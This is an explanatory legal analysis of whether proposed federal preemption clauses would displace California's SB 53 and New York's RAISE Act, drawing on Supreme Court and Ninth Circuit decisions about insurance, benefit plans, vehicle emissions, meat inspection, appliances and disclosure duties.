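# Do Federal Bills Against State Regulation of "AI Models" Reach California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act?

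## What preemption is and why the wording matters here

Preemption is the rule in United States law that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. It could affect two state AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both place safety, disclosure and reporting duties on companies that train very large AI models, and both identify those companies by computing power and revenue. Since May 2025 members of Congress have made several proposals to block state AI laws, and the description of which laws would be blocked has kept changing. The 2025 text covered laws "regulating artificial intelligence models". A House draft of June 2026 covered laws regulating the "development" of models, and later bills covered obligations on AI developers.

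Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. The June text by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which would preempt state laws for three years, was still a draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC contested every federal preemption move from December 2025 through the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the November midterms, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, will leave the patchwork of state laws in place but could bring a federal standard. Any claim about what a preemption clause would do to SB 53 or the RAISE Act is therefore a forecast of how judges would interpret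 text that has not been enacted.

### Models, systems, developers and deployers

Suppose a hotel puts a booking assistant on its website. The assistant runs on an AI model, a trained program (in practice a very large file of numbers) that takes in text and produces text. The whole assistant is an AI system, which includes the model, the chat window, the link to the room database and the instructions that keep it on the subject of rooms. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the hotel, which offers the assistant but didn't build the model, is a deployer. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model is both.

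A state could regulate any of these. It could forbid models that explain how to make nerve agents, require tests of booking assistants, make hotels tell guests that they are talking to a machine, or make the company that trained the model publish a safety plan. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly take the last approach. A preemption clause has an object, which is the thing, activity or person that states may not regulate. Difficulty arises when the object of the federal clause is one item in the hotel example and the state's rule regulates another.

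### Express and conflict preemption

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, whatever their own state's law provides. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer that Congress's own research staff wrote for legislators, divides the ways this happens into two. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause into a statute that identifies the state laws that must give way. In implied preemption there is no such clause on the point, and a court infers the result from the structure and purpose of the federal law. The main kind of implied preemption for present purposes is conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. (Courts also find implied preemption where federal rules fill a whole field, as with nuclear safety.)

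Generic drugs provide a clear example of conflict preemption. Federal law barred generic manufacturers from changing the label that the Food and Drug Administration had approved, while one state's tort law in effect required a stronger warning. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the state duty. Airline deregulation provides an example of express preemption. In 1978 Congress barred states from enacting or enforcing laws relating to the "rates, routes, or services" of airlines. An airline challenging a state law under that clause has to show that the law relates to one of those subjects, but need not show that obeying it would mean violating federal law.

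The argument over the AI bills is mostly about express preemption, as in the airline example, because no federal statute yet sets safety duties for the largest developers that SB 53 or the RAISE Act could contradict. The Congressional Research Service warns legislators that including a preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption. It cites a 2000 decision in which federal car-safety rules displaced state claims that the statute's preemption clause did not reach. A future AI law with a narrow clause and extensive federal duties might therefore displace more state law than its clause describes.

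EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. Agency regulations can in fact preempt state law, as the primer notes, but an agency needs authority from Congress to make them, so even preemption by an agency depends on what Congress writes.

### How judges read a preemption clause

The Supreme Court calls the purpose of Congress the "ultimate touchstone" in preemption cases, but it looks for that purpose primarily in the text, then in the structure and aims of the whole statute. Small differences in wording can change the result. The Court has called clauses about state laws "related to" a subject "deliberatively expansive", and under them a state law can be preempted merely because it refers to the protected subject or has a significant indirect effect on it. "Covering" is narrower, as a 1993 case about a collision at a railway crossing shows. The statute there let states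 regulate until a federal rule covered the same subject matter. The Court rejected the claim that the train had been going too fast, because federal speed limits covered train speeds, but allowed the claim that the crossing lacked adequate warning devices, because the federal rules did not substantially cover that subject.

A qualifying phrase can also narrow a preemption clause. Congress barred state laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking companies, but added "with respect to the transportation of property". In 2013 the Court held that the clause did not preempt a claim about the storage and disposal of a towed car, because storage is not transportation. It said the added phrase "massively" limited the clause. When drafters borrow wording from another law, courts also look to past interpretations of that wording. The Court interpreted the airline clause in light of its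 earlier decisions on a similar clause about employee benefit plans, even though the two subjects are otherwise unrelated.

The clause is followed by exceptions, which lawyers call savings clauses, that keep some categories of state law in force. Judges can read limiting language like this very literally, as the Supreme Court did in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016). Three public utilities in Puerto Rico owed more than $20 billion, and in 2014 the island passed a statute that let them restructure their debts. The federal Bankruptcy Code bars states from imposing such schemes on creditors who refuse. However, in 1984 Congress had changed the Code's definition of a state to leave out Puerto Rico in one respect, "defining who may be a debtor" in Chapter 9 cases, which involve insolvent municipalities and public agencies. Puerto Rico argued that the amendment exempted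 it from the whole chapter, including the prohibition. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, held that the amendment only stopped Puerto Rico from authorizing its utilities to file for federal bankruptcy. The ban on state restructuring schemes still applied, so the utilities could use neither Chapter 9 nor the island's own statute.

### The presumption against preemption

*Franklin* is better known for one sentence about close cases. Since 1947 the Supreme Court has at times started from a presumption that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless that was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". The presumption rests on respect for the states as governments in their own right. In a 2005 pesticide case, the Court said that even if the manufacturer's reading of the preemption clause had been as plausible as the Court's, the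 judges would have had a duty to choose the reading that left state law in force.

Thomas wrote in *Franklin* that where a statute "contains an express preemption clause", the Court does not invoke any presumption against preemption and instead focuses on the "plain wording of the clause". Lower courts have since disagreed about how much that sentence changed. The Congressional Research Service counted four federal appeals courts, the Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits, that no longer apply the presumption in express preemption cases. The Third Circuit kept it for subjects that states have historically regulated, reasoning that *Franklin* did not concern one. That is a fair point about the facts, since federal law had expressly barred state municipal bankruptcy schemes for decades, but Thomas's sentence contains no such limit.

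A federal court hearing a challenge to SB 53 would probably start without the presumption against preemption because California is in the Ninth Circuit, although a Ninth Circuit judge remarked in 2023 that there was "much confusion" about *Franklin*'s breadth. The primer does not count the Second Circuit, which includes New York, on either side.

The newest example is another pesticide case, *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 25, 2026. The case concerned claims that the maker of the weedkiller Roundup should have warned users about cancer. According to Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, the federal pesticide statute's preemption clause bars such claims where the Environmental Protection Agency has registered the product and approved a label without a cancer warning. The justices split seven to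 two over what the clause meant. The majority thought the case easy because the statute expressly forbids any state departure from federal labeling requirements, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). The dissenters thought the state duty ran parallel to the federal one and so did not depart from it. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan joined Justice Kavanaugh's majority, and Justice Gorsuch joined Justice Jackson's dissent, so the party of the president who appointed a justice is a poor guide to how that justice will read a preemption clause.

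The law firm Reed Smith's *"Different from" and "in addition to" mean what they say* argues that *Durnell* further proves that the presumption against preemption no longer applies in express preemption cases, and directs that argument at the "recalcitrant" Third Circuit. The article takes one side of an unresolved dispute, but *Franklin* and *Durnell* together give states little reason to count on the presumption. This matters for the AI laws because, if "regulating artificial intelligence models" could plausibly either include or exclude a duty on a company, the presumption would have favored California's reading. Without it, California has to persuade a judge that its reading is the better one.

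### A clause has to protect somebody

The Constitution also limits the form a preemption clause can take. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal provision that made it unlawful for states to "authorize" sports betting. The sports leagues had sued after New Jersey repealed part of its own betting ban. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. Lawyers call this the anticommandeering rule.

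The provision's defenders had argued that it was ordinary preemption. Justice Alito answered that a preemption provision must exercise a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private actors. The betting provision failed the second requirement because it bound only the states. A citizen who opened a betting shop would not have violated it, and it gave nobody a federal right to open one.

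The airline clause is worded much the same way, providing that "no State" shall enact or enforce certain laws, but Alito warned against being misled by phrasing. In substance, he wrote, the clause gives airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct", subject only to federal constraints. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* states the rule that Congress preempts state law in the course of regulating private actors directly.

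The 2025 AI proposal was also a bar on the states. To defend it under *Murphy*, the federal government would have had to argue that it gave private parties a right, presumably the right to build and use AI free of state rules of the described kind. A challenger could reply that airlines remained subject to some federal constraints, whereas a moratorium with no federal rules behind it contains only an order to the states. Both sides could cite *Murphy*. Alito described federal immigration law as giving people a right to be free of additional state registration requirements, which suggests that freedom from state rules can itself be the right, but that freedom accompanied a full set of federal registration rules.

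*Murphy* also complicates the simplest defense of SB 53, which is that a federal clause about models doesn't reach a state law about companies. Because a model cannot hold a right, any valid clause about models has to protect the people or firms that make, sell or use them, and developers are the obvious candidates. A weaker version of the defense is still possible, because the right the clause gives developers might be narrow. A developer could be free from state rules on what its model may do and still owe the state a published safety plan.

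### Two questions inside one phrase

The 2025 wording refers to laws "regulating artificial intelligence models". One provision of SB 53 requires a large frontier developer, roughly a high-revenue company that has trained one of the very largest models, to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Whether that duty "regulates" a "model" depends on two separate points.

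One question is whether a law about a company is also a law about its product. On a facial test, which goes by what the state law's text names and commands, California has a good case that its law does not regulate models, because the duty falls on a company and the law does not specify what any model may or may not produce. A functional test, which goes by what the law does in practice, favors the view that it does regulate models. The company owes the duty only because it trained a certain kind of model, the required framework is about the dangers of such models, and following it may mean testing a model further or holding it back. Similarly, a rule that restaurants must train their cooks in hygiene is addressed to restaurants but also concerns food.

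The word connecting "state laws" to "AI models" matters as much as the term "AI models" itself. If Congress had barred state laws "related to" AI models, SB 53 would likely have been preempted. Under the benefit-plan decisions, a state law refers to a protected subject if that subject's existence is "essential" to the law's operation, and SB 53 places duties on frontier developers, who cannot exist without frontier models. A law "regulating" AI models must do more than refer to them, and California's argument depends on that difference.

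Another question is whether a duty to disclose counts as regulation. A state can argue that a publication rule leaves a company free to build what it likes and only lets outsiders see how it works. The counterargument is that a legal command backed by penalties is regulation in the ordinary sense of the word, and that a company that must show its safety plan to the public has a reason to write a better one. Neither argument fully fits SB 53's framework duty, which requires a company to publish a safety plan and then follow it. Publishing the plan is disclosure, but the duty to follow it binds the company's conduct, even though the company chose the plan's contents. A judge could find that the preemption clause covers the duty to follow the plan but not the duty to publish it.

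If a preemption clause named developers, states could no longer avoid it by arguing that their laws regulate companies rather than products. Whether a disclosure requirement counts as "regulating" would remain unsettled, unless the drafters also replaced that word with one like "obligations", which in ordinary English includes a duty to publish.

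## Court decisions since 1969 on laws about a company and laws about its business or product

Judges have long had to decide whether a state law about a company is also a law about what the company makes or does. Congress has written clauses about insurance, employee benefit plans, vehicle emissions, slaughterhouses and household appliances, and in each field someone has argued that a rule or contract fell outside the clause because it concerned something slightly different. In three decisions between 1969 and 1987, the Supreme Court read the clause as covering only the subject its noun named. In three decisions from 2004 onward, federal courts refused to let a state avoid a clause by addressing its rule to a different person or stage of business. A Kentucky health insurance case from 2003 combines the two approaches.

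### "Business of insurance" and "business of insurers"

From 1869 until 1944, the Supreme Court held that issuing an insurance policy was not commerce, which left insurance regulation to the states. After the Court reversed itself, Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Unlike a preemption clause, the Act's central clause protects state law from federal law. An act of Congress cannot override a state law enacted "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance" unless the federal act specifically relates to insurance.

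The Supreme Court limited that protection in *SEC v. National Securities, Inc.* (1969). National Securities, which controlled one life insurance company, bought control of another, Producers Life, and asked its 14,000 shareholders to approve a merger of the two. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission sued, alleging that the letters to shareholders were misleading, partly because they left out that the shareholders would bear some of the cost of the takeover. The defendants replied that Arizona's insurance director had already approved the merger after finding, as state law required, that it was not inequitable to shareholders. They argued that a federal suit would override a state insurance law.

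Justice Marshall, writing for the Court, rejected the argument. He wrote that the clause protected state regulation of the insurance business, which did not include everything that insurance companies do. That business centered on the relationship between an insurer and its policyholders, and included setting rates, selling and advertising policies, and licensing insurance agents. Arizona's rule applied only to insurance companies, but Marshall treated that as one of the "mere matters of form" that "need not detain us". The rule protected shareholders, which made it securities regulation.

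A facial test would have favored Arizona, since its rule named only insurance companies. Marshall used a functional test, asking whom the rule protected and in what relationship, and found that the rule fell outside the clause. A functional test can therefore narrow a clause's reach as well as extend it.

Marshall also considered the Arizona statute's provisions separately. Another provision required the director to find that the merger would not substantially reduce the security of policyholders, which clearly did concern the business of insurance. The Court still allowed the Commission to seek to unwind the merger, because any harm to Arizona's policyholder protections was very indirect. Arizona had permitted the merger but had not ordered it, so a federal court could undo it without contradicting a state order.

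Ten years later, in *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the same phrase to a private contract. Blue Shield of Texas sold policies under which a customer paid $2 for each prescription at any pharmacy that had an agreement with the insurer. Blue Shield reimbursed the pharmacy only for the cost of acquiring the drug, so the pharmacy made money only if dispensing the prescription cost it less than $2. Eighteen owners of independent pharmacies in San Antonio sued, alleging that the agreements fixed prices in violation of antitrust law. Blue Shield relied on the 1945 Act, which exempts the "business of insurance" from antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it.

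The Court held, by five votes to four, that the agreements were not the business of insurance. Justice Stewart wrote that Congress had exempted the "business of insurance", not the "business of insurers". Insurance means taking on and spreading risk. Blue Shield did that in its policies, but in its agreements with pharmacies it was buying goods and services cheaply. Blue Shield argued that lower costs could mean lower premiums and made it a more reliable insurer. Stewart rejected this argument because almost every decision by an insurer's managers affects its costs, so the exemption would cover nearly everything the company did. In 1982 the Court followed *Royal Drug* in holding that an insurer's use of a chiropractors' peer review committee was not the business of insurance either.

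The insurance decisions establish that a clause about an activity doesn't cover everything that companies engaged in it do. They help states less than that rule suggests, because in both cases the narrow reading let federal law apply more widely. Arizona's statute lost its protection, and Blue Shield had to face an antitrust suit. Stewart also relied on the principle that courts interpret exemptions from antitrust law narrowly, and no equivalent principle exists for preemption clauses in general.

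### Benefit plans and benefits

A state did win with this kind of argument in the Supreme Court's *Fort Halifax Packing Co., Inc. v. Coyne* (1987). The federal statute was the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which regulates employers' pension and health plans. Its preemption clause displaces state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan". Because "relate to" is broad, the case is a good test of how much the noun after it can still limit the clause's reach.

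In May 1981 the Fort Halifax company closed its poultry plant in Winslow, Maine, and laid off almost everyone who worked there. A Maine statute required any employer that closed a plant of 100 or more workers to give those with at least three years' service a week's pay for every year they had worked, unless a contract already provided for severance pay. Ninety-three employees qualified for a total of about $256,600, in individual amounts from $490 to $11,500. The company argued that ERISA, the federal benefits law, preempted the statute. It reasoned that because ERISA listed severance pay as a benefit, a state law about severance pay was a law about benefit plans.

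Justice Brennan's majority opinion first noted that Congress had written "plan", and that the statute never treated "plan" and "benefit" as equivalent. Brennan then explained why Congress might have cared about the difference. An employer that pays benefits continuously has to decide who is eligible, calculate amounts, monitor its funds and keep records. If each state had its own rules for those tasks, a national employer would need a different system in each, and might cut benefits or drop them. Maine's law required a single set of payments, triggered by an event that might never happen, and the company needed no administrative scheme to make them. The company did not claim that the law had hindered the running of its own retirement plan.

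By contrast, federal courts had struck down a Hawaii law requiring employers to provide comprehensive health coverage. That law would have forced an employer either to change its existing plan to meet Hawaii's terms or to run a separate one.

The justices disagreed most sharply about whether states could evade preemption. Maine's highest court had upheld the severance law on a different theory, that ERISA protected only plans that employers had created for themselves. Brennan rejected that theory because it would have let a state require directly what it was forbidden to regulate. In footnote 12, he added that a state could not escape preemption by "formally characterizing" an obligation as a one-time payment if meeting it took an ongoing program. Justice White, in a dissent that three others joined, wrote that the majority had created a loophole anyway, because states could dictate a wide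 range of benefits by describing them as not "administrative".

White had a good precedent in an earlier ruling, affirmed by the Court, that treated a textile company's severance policy as an ERISA plan even though the company paid the money automatically and had set up almost none of the usual procedures. Brennan answered that the textile company had promised severance to each employee who left, year after year, and had issued a manual on eligibility and payment. That distinction is plausible but narrow, and it depends on how a company would carry out its obligation. Maine won because of a difference between two nouns, but the Court also looked at what the law required employers to do to confirm that the difference applied.

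### Kentucky's rules for health insurers

The dispute in *Fort Halifax* was over ERISA's preemption clause itself. In *Kentucky Association of Health Plans, Inc. v. Miller* (2003), the Supreme Court interpreted ERISA's exception for state laws that regulate insurance. Health maintenance organizations, insurers that provide care through contracted doctors and hospitals, kept their networks small so that doctors would accept lower fees in exchange for more patients. Kentucky required health insurers to admit any doctor or hospital willing to meet their terms, and it had a similar rule for chiropractors. The insurers argued that ERISA preempted both rules and that the exception did not save them because, under *Royal Drug*, a contract between an insurer and a doctor was not insurance.

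Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, upheld Kentucky's laws. He repeated that the exception saves laws that regulate insurance, "not insurers", and gave a test for telling the two apart. *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Kentucky "Any Willing Provider" Laws*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes the test: the state law must be "specifically directed toward entities engaged in insurance" and must "substantially affect the risk pooling arrangement between the insurer and the insured".

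Scalia looked to the text of the statutes to decide whom they were directed toward. The insurers had objected that Kentucky was also regulating doctors, who could no longer join a covered insurer's exclusive network. He replied that the statutes, by their terms, put duties only on insurers and health plans. A rule for one party to a contract will almost always affect the other party, but that effect does not change whom the rule is directed toward.

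For the risk-pooling requirement, Scalia looked at practical effect and gave two examples that are useful well beyond insurance. If a state required every lawyer to attend ten hours of classes a year, it would be regulating the practice of law, even though sitting in a class is not practicing law, because the classes would be a condition of practicing and would substantially affect the service that clients receive. If a state required insurance companies to pay their janitors twice the minimum wage, that would also be a condition of doing insurance business, but it would not regulate insurance, because it would not affect the bargain between insurer and customer. Kentucky's laws were more like the class requirement, because they increased the number of doctors a customer could use and so changed what insurers and customers could agree to.

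This reasoning did not require the Court to overrule *Royal Drug*, which concerned whether a company's own conduct counted as insurance. The Kentucky case concerned what a state law regulated, and a law can regulate insurance by controlling conduct that is not itself insurance.

*Miller* is a middle case because its test requires a law to regulate a particular kind of company, but that alone is not enough. A duty on a company regulates its business when the duty substantially affects what the customer gets. The decision helped Kentucky only because the words "regulates insurance" appeared in an exception to preemption. If Congress put a similar phrase into a preemption clause, the same broad reading of "regulates" would displace more state law. To use the test in another field, a court would also need a substitute for risk pooling, which is specific to insurance.

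### Fleet buyers and emission standards

A year later Scalia wrote the opinion that states most often have to explain away when they say their rule applies to someone else. In 2000 the air quality district for the Los Angeles area adopted six rules for operators of fleets of vehicles such as street sweepers, garbage trucks, city buses and airport shuttles. An operator adding or replacing a vehicle had to choose one that ran on an alternative fuel such as natural gas or, under two of the rules, one that met strict California emission specifications. Operators who violated the rules faced fines.

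The federal Clean Air Act bars states and local governments from imposing their own "standard relating to the control of emissions" on new vehicles. The district argued that a "standard" was a command to manufacturers, and that its rules governed only buyers. Manufacturers could still build and sell whatever the law already allowed. The trial court and the Ninth Circuit accepted this argument.

The Supreme Court rejected it by eight votes to one in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004). Scalia relied on a dictionary definition of a standard as a criterion or test. An emission standard is thus a criterion that a vehicle must meet, such as emitting no more than a certain amount of a pollutant, carrying a certain device, or having some other design feature that controls emissions. Scalia wrote that the district had confused the standard with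 the means of enforcing it. A government can enforce the same standard by punishing the manufacturer who sells a vehicle that violates it or the customer who buys one, and the clause prohibits both. He added that a manufacturer's right to sell a federally approved vehicle is meaningless if nobody may buy it, and that if one district could adopt such rules, every state and city could.

Justice Souter's dissent agreed that federal law would preempt a state ban on all purchases of vehicles that failed some new state test, because the ban would have the same effect as regulating manufacturers. He therefore did not defend a general distinction between buyers and sellers. He would have upheld the Los Angeles rules for two reasons. First, Congress had acted because car makers feared having to build for 50 different state standards, and these rules forced nobody to build anything, since they excused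 an operator whenever no cleaner engine was commercially available. Second, Souter applied the presumption against preemption, which the majority did not use. Scalia answered that once a cleaner vehicle was on sale, the rules would create a demand for it "not generated by the market" and so would compel production.

Souter's test was in one respect more functional than Scalia's, although people tend to describe this decision as a triumph of function over form. Souter asked whether a rule in fact coerced manufacturers. Scalia asked whether it contained a criterion for vehicles and a penalty. If it did, he thought the clause applied regardless of who had to obey the rule or how much the market moved. His approach still requires a criterion for the product, so a rule about a fleet operator's hiring or bookkeeping would not contain an emission standard, even if the operator ran only diesel trucks.

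The Court sent the case back rather than strike down all six rules. It left the lower courts to consider, among other things, whether some rules governed only a public body's own purchases and whether the clause applied to leases and used vehicles. It also did not rule on voluntary incentive programs, noting that they differ significantly from commands.

### A ban on selling meat

In 2008 the Humane Society released an undercover video of workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging, kicking and electrically shocking cows that could not walk. The state legislature responded by strengthening a criminal statute on animals that cannot walk. The law barred slaughterhouses from buying, selling, receiving or butchering these animals or selling their meat for food, and required slaughterhouses to euthanize them immediately. Violators faced up to a year in jail and a $20,000 fine. A trade association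 sued on behalf of slaughterhouses that handled pigs, because federal inspectors often allow a pig that cannot walk to be slaughtered after closer examination.

The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from imposing requirements on the "premises, facilities and operations" of inspected slaughterhouses that add to or differ from the federal ones. The Ninth Circuit had upheld California's law, reasoning that the law regulated which animals could become meat and not how they were inspected and slaughtered. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in January 2012.

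In the Supreme Court's *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), most of the statute was easy to classify because it regulated what a slaughterhouse did with an animal on its premises. The ban on selling meat was harder. The federal government acknowledged that the federal preemption clause does not usually stop states from regulating a slaughterhouse's commercial sales, and a sale happens after operations are over. The Humane Society argued that the ban therefore gave slaughterhouses at most an incentive to change their operations. Justice Kagan replied that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses to structure their operations" as the rest of the statute required. Otherwise, she wrote, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way, which would "make a mockery" of the clause. She cited the Los Angeles fleet decision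 in support.

Kagan nevertheless gave weight to what the clause named. The Humane Society had said it would be strange if California could regulate a purchase made at a distant farm but not the same purchase made at the slaughterhouse gate. She replied that the distinction between activities on the site and dealings elsewhere was "a fundamental feature" of the clause, because Congress had written about premises and operations, not slaughterhouse companies.

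She also distinguished state laws that ban the slaughter of horses for human consumption, which two other appeals courts had upheld. Without approving those decisions, she observed that under such a ban nobody orders or delivers horses, so the slaughterhouse's daily work doesn't change. Pigs, however, often become unable to walk during transport or after delivery, so California's law would affect that work every day. A total ban on slaughtering one kind of animal might therefore survive even though a rule about handling another kind does not. That result is odd if the only concern is how heavily a state burdens a business, but it makes sense if the question is whether the state has regulated what the clause names.

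### Gas pipes and gas stoves

The most far-reaching case concerns a rule that did not mention the federally regulated product. In July 2019 the city of Berkeley, California, banned natural gas piping beyond the meter in new buildings, with exceptions for public interest or physical impossibility. The ordinance stated that it did not require anyone to install a specific appliance. A restaurant association sued under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which sets efficiency standards for many household and commercial appliances. Once a standard applies to a product, the Act displaces state and local regulations "concerning the energy efficiency, energy use, or water use" of that product.

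The trial judge applied essentially a facial test and dismissed the claim because the ordinance did not "facially regulate or mandate any particular type of product or appliance" and its effect on appliances was at best indirect. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed in *California Restaurant Association v. City of Berkeley*, first in 2023 and then in an amended opinion of January 2024. Judge Bumatay wrote that limits to direct or facial regulation "do not appear" in the text of the Act. He reasoned that a gas stove is useless in a building without gas pipes, so Berkeley had taken "a more circuitous route to the same result" as a ban on the stoves.

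The panel had textual support that courts in most similar disputes will lack. Another part of the Act lists conditions under which state and local building codes about appliances' energy use are not preempted. Congress must therefore have expected the preemption clause to cover at least some building codes, even though those codes regulate buildings rather than appliances. Bumatay described the holding as limited to the Act's application to building codes and to this ordinance. The federal government had urged a narrower reading, under which the Act preempts only energy conservation standards that operate directly on the products.

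Judge O'Scannlain, one of the three judges on the panel, agreed with the ruling's result only because circuit precedent prevented him from applying a presumption against preemption, in what he considered a "deeply troubled area of law". When the full court voted not to rehear the case, Judge Friedland wrote a dissent that seven other judges joined in full or in most respects, and three more judges agreed with it in a separate statement. Friedland argued that the ordinance did not affect "energy use" as the Act uses the phrase, and urged future courts not to repeat the panel's mistakes. The decision binds trial courts in California and the rest of the Ninth Circuit, but federal courts in New York are free to follow Friedland's dissent instead. The decision is good evidence that a facial argument can fail, but it does little to show that every rule with a serious effect on a product counts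 as a rule about that product.

### What separated the two groups

The Court did not decide any of these cases solely by who had to obey the state law. Arizona's rule applied only to insurance companies, but the Court held that it was not insurance regulation. The Los Angeles rules applied to bus and shuttle operators, whom the federal clause did not mention, but the Court held that the rules could still be vehicle standards. Who had to obey the law mattered only in *Miller*, where the Court also required a substantial effect on the insurance bargain. A state's argument that its law regulates companies therefore does not settle a case by itself.

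A better guide is whether someone could obey the state law without changing the thing named in the federal clause. Arizona could protect shareholders without altering any insurance policy, and the poultry company could pay its former workers without changing how it ran its retirement plan. By contrast, a Los Angeles shuttle company could comply only by choosing a vehicle with the required characteristics. The California slaughterhouse had to handle its pigs differently, and the Berkeley restaurant in a new building could not use a gas stove. *Miller*'s examples of janitors and lawyers also fit, since the janitors' pay does not change the insurance product, while the classes are meant to improve the lawyer's work.

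The connecting words in these clauses had a limited effect. "Relating to" and "concerning" in the vehicle and appliance clauses helped the challengers, but the equally broad "relate to" did not help the company in *Fort Halifax*. Scalia's fleet opinion depended on the meaning of "standard" rather than on "relating to". A broad connecting phrase extends a clause beyond its object, but a court still has to identify the object first.

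Judges also asked what would happen if other states copied the law. If every state could restrict buyers or ban sales, the vehicle and meat clauses would protect very little. The severance case was close because the justices disagreed on this point. Brennan thought few benefits could take the form of a single payment, while White expected states to relabel many of them. The worry was more serious when federal rules covered the same conduct. Federal agencies certified the vehicles and inspected the pigs, and the state rules would have replaced federal choices with local ones. No federal rule set what the Maine company had to pay when it closed a plant, and the Court saw no conflict between Arizona's protection of policyholders and the Commission's protection of shareholders.

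These decisions weaken the facial test. Lower courts accepted some version of it for the Los Angeles fleet rules, the California meat law and the Berkeley ordinance, and a higher court reversed each time. Congress can require something closer to a facial test through its choice of words, as it did in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial e-mail. Without such wording, a court will probably apply a functional test, considering the state law's effect on the object Congress named and not on the company's affairs as a whole.

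The decisions give the least guidance on laws like Scalia's ten hours of classes, which are meant to improve a product but set no specification for it. Under *Miller*, such a law "regulates" the practice of law. Under the definition in *Engine Manufacturers*, it would probably not be a "standard" for legal services, because it contains no criterion that the services must meet. The choice between the general verb "regulate" and the more specific noun "standard" could therefore decide whether a federal statute reaches such a law.

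## Court decisions on whether a duty to disclose or report counts as regulation

A company can comply with a state law that only requires it to disclose or report information without changing its product. Under the reasoning of the fleet and slaughterhouse cases, that should help the state. Courts have reached mixed results in disputes over medical claims, cigarettes and pesticides. The clearest loss for a state came in a case where the federal statute was itself largely about reporting.

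### Vermont's health-claims database

Vermont kept a database of medical claims to help officials, insurers and patients compare the cost and quality of care. State law required health insurers and other payers to supply the data. Almost 20 states had similar databases or were building them. Liberty Mutual, an insurance company that paid its own employees' medical bills, ran a health plan for more than 80,000 people across all 50 states. Only 137 of them were in Vermont, too few to require the plan itself to report. But the company that processed its claims, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, served several thousand Vermonters and did have to report.

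In August 2011 Vermont ordered Blue Cross to hand over its files and threatened fines of up to $2,000 a day. Liberty Mutual told Blue Cross to refuse, and sued, arguing that ERISA, the benefits law from the Maine severance case, preempted Vermont's statute. The trial judge sided with Vermont, reasoning that the statute's effect on benefit plans was "so peripheral". The Second Circuit reversed, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in March 2016 by six votes to two.

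In the majority opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, Justice Kennedy explained that ERISA preempts state laws that "relate to" benefit plans, either by referring to them or by having an impermissible "connection with" them. A law has that connection if it governs "a central matter of plan administration" or interferes with nationally uniform administration. Vermont's law covered every kind of payer and did not single out ERISA plans, so the dispute was about whether it had an impermissible connection with them.

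Kennedy's answer depended on how ERISA protects workers, which is by making plans follow set procedures rather than by guaranteeing particular benefits. Many of those procedures concern information. A plan must describe its rules to members, give reasons when it denies a claim, file an annual financial report with the Secretary of Labor and keep records that others can use to check the report. Violations can bring civil and criminal penalties. Kennedy therefore wrote that reporting, disclosure and recordkeeping are "central to, and an essential part of," plan administration under ERISA. The Secretary of Labor, rather than the states, could decide whether plans should report more.

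Vermont objected that Liberty Mutual had not shown that the law cost it anything. Kennedy replied that a company can sue before several states have imposed inconsistent duties. Vermont also pointed out that its law served public health, while ERISA protects plan members, but the majority held that this different purpose did not prevent preemption. Kennedy allowed for laws that involve reporting only incidentally, such as hospital taxes, a distinction covered in Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reaffirms ERISA Preemption Doctrine* (2016). That exception may be narrow, since Mann (2016), in *Opinion analysis*, described the ruling as protecting plans from all but "the most trivial state recordkeeping requirements".

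Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sotomayor, dissented in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (2016). She would have asked what each government wanted the information for. The federal reports help the Labor Department judge whether a plan is solvent and well run. Vermont asked nothing about plan finances and did not collect data on denied claims, so it was not checking whether plans kept their promises. Ginsburg considered reporting "ancillary" to the subjects ERISA governs, such as benefit levels and claims processing. She noted that the Court had upheld a hospital tax and a wage law that required some filing or recordkeeping. She also saw no evidence of a real burden, since Blue Cross already held the data and mainly had to send it in a prescribed format.

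The majority rejected Ginsburg's distinction, which would have helped a state AI law whose reports served a different purpose from any federal ones. States have a better chance of distinguishing *Gobeille* by the text of ERISA's preemption clause. "Relate to" is much broader than "regulating", and Justice Thomas, who joined the majority, wrote that the clause "may be the most expansive express pre-emption provision in any federal statute". The decision also depended on an existing federal reporting system. A bare ban on state AI laws would not create one, but a federal AI statute with its own transparency rules would, making state reports on the same subjects more vulnerable.

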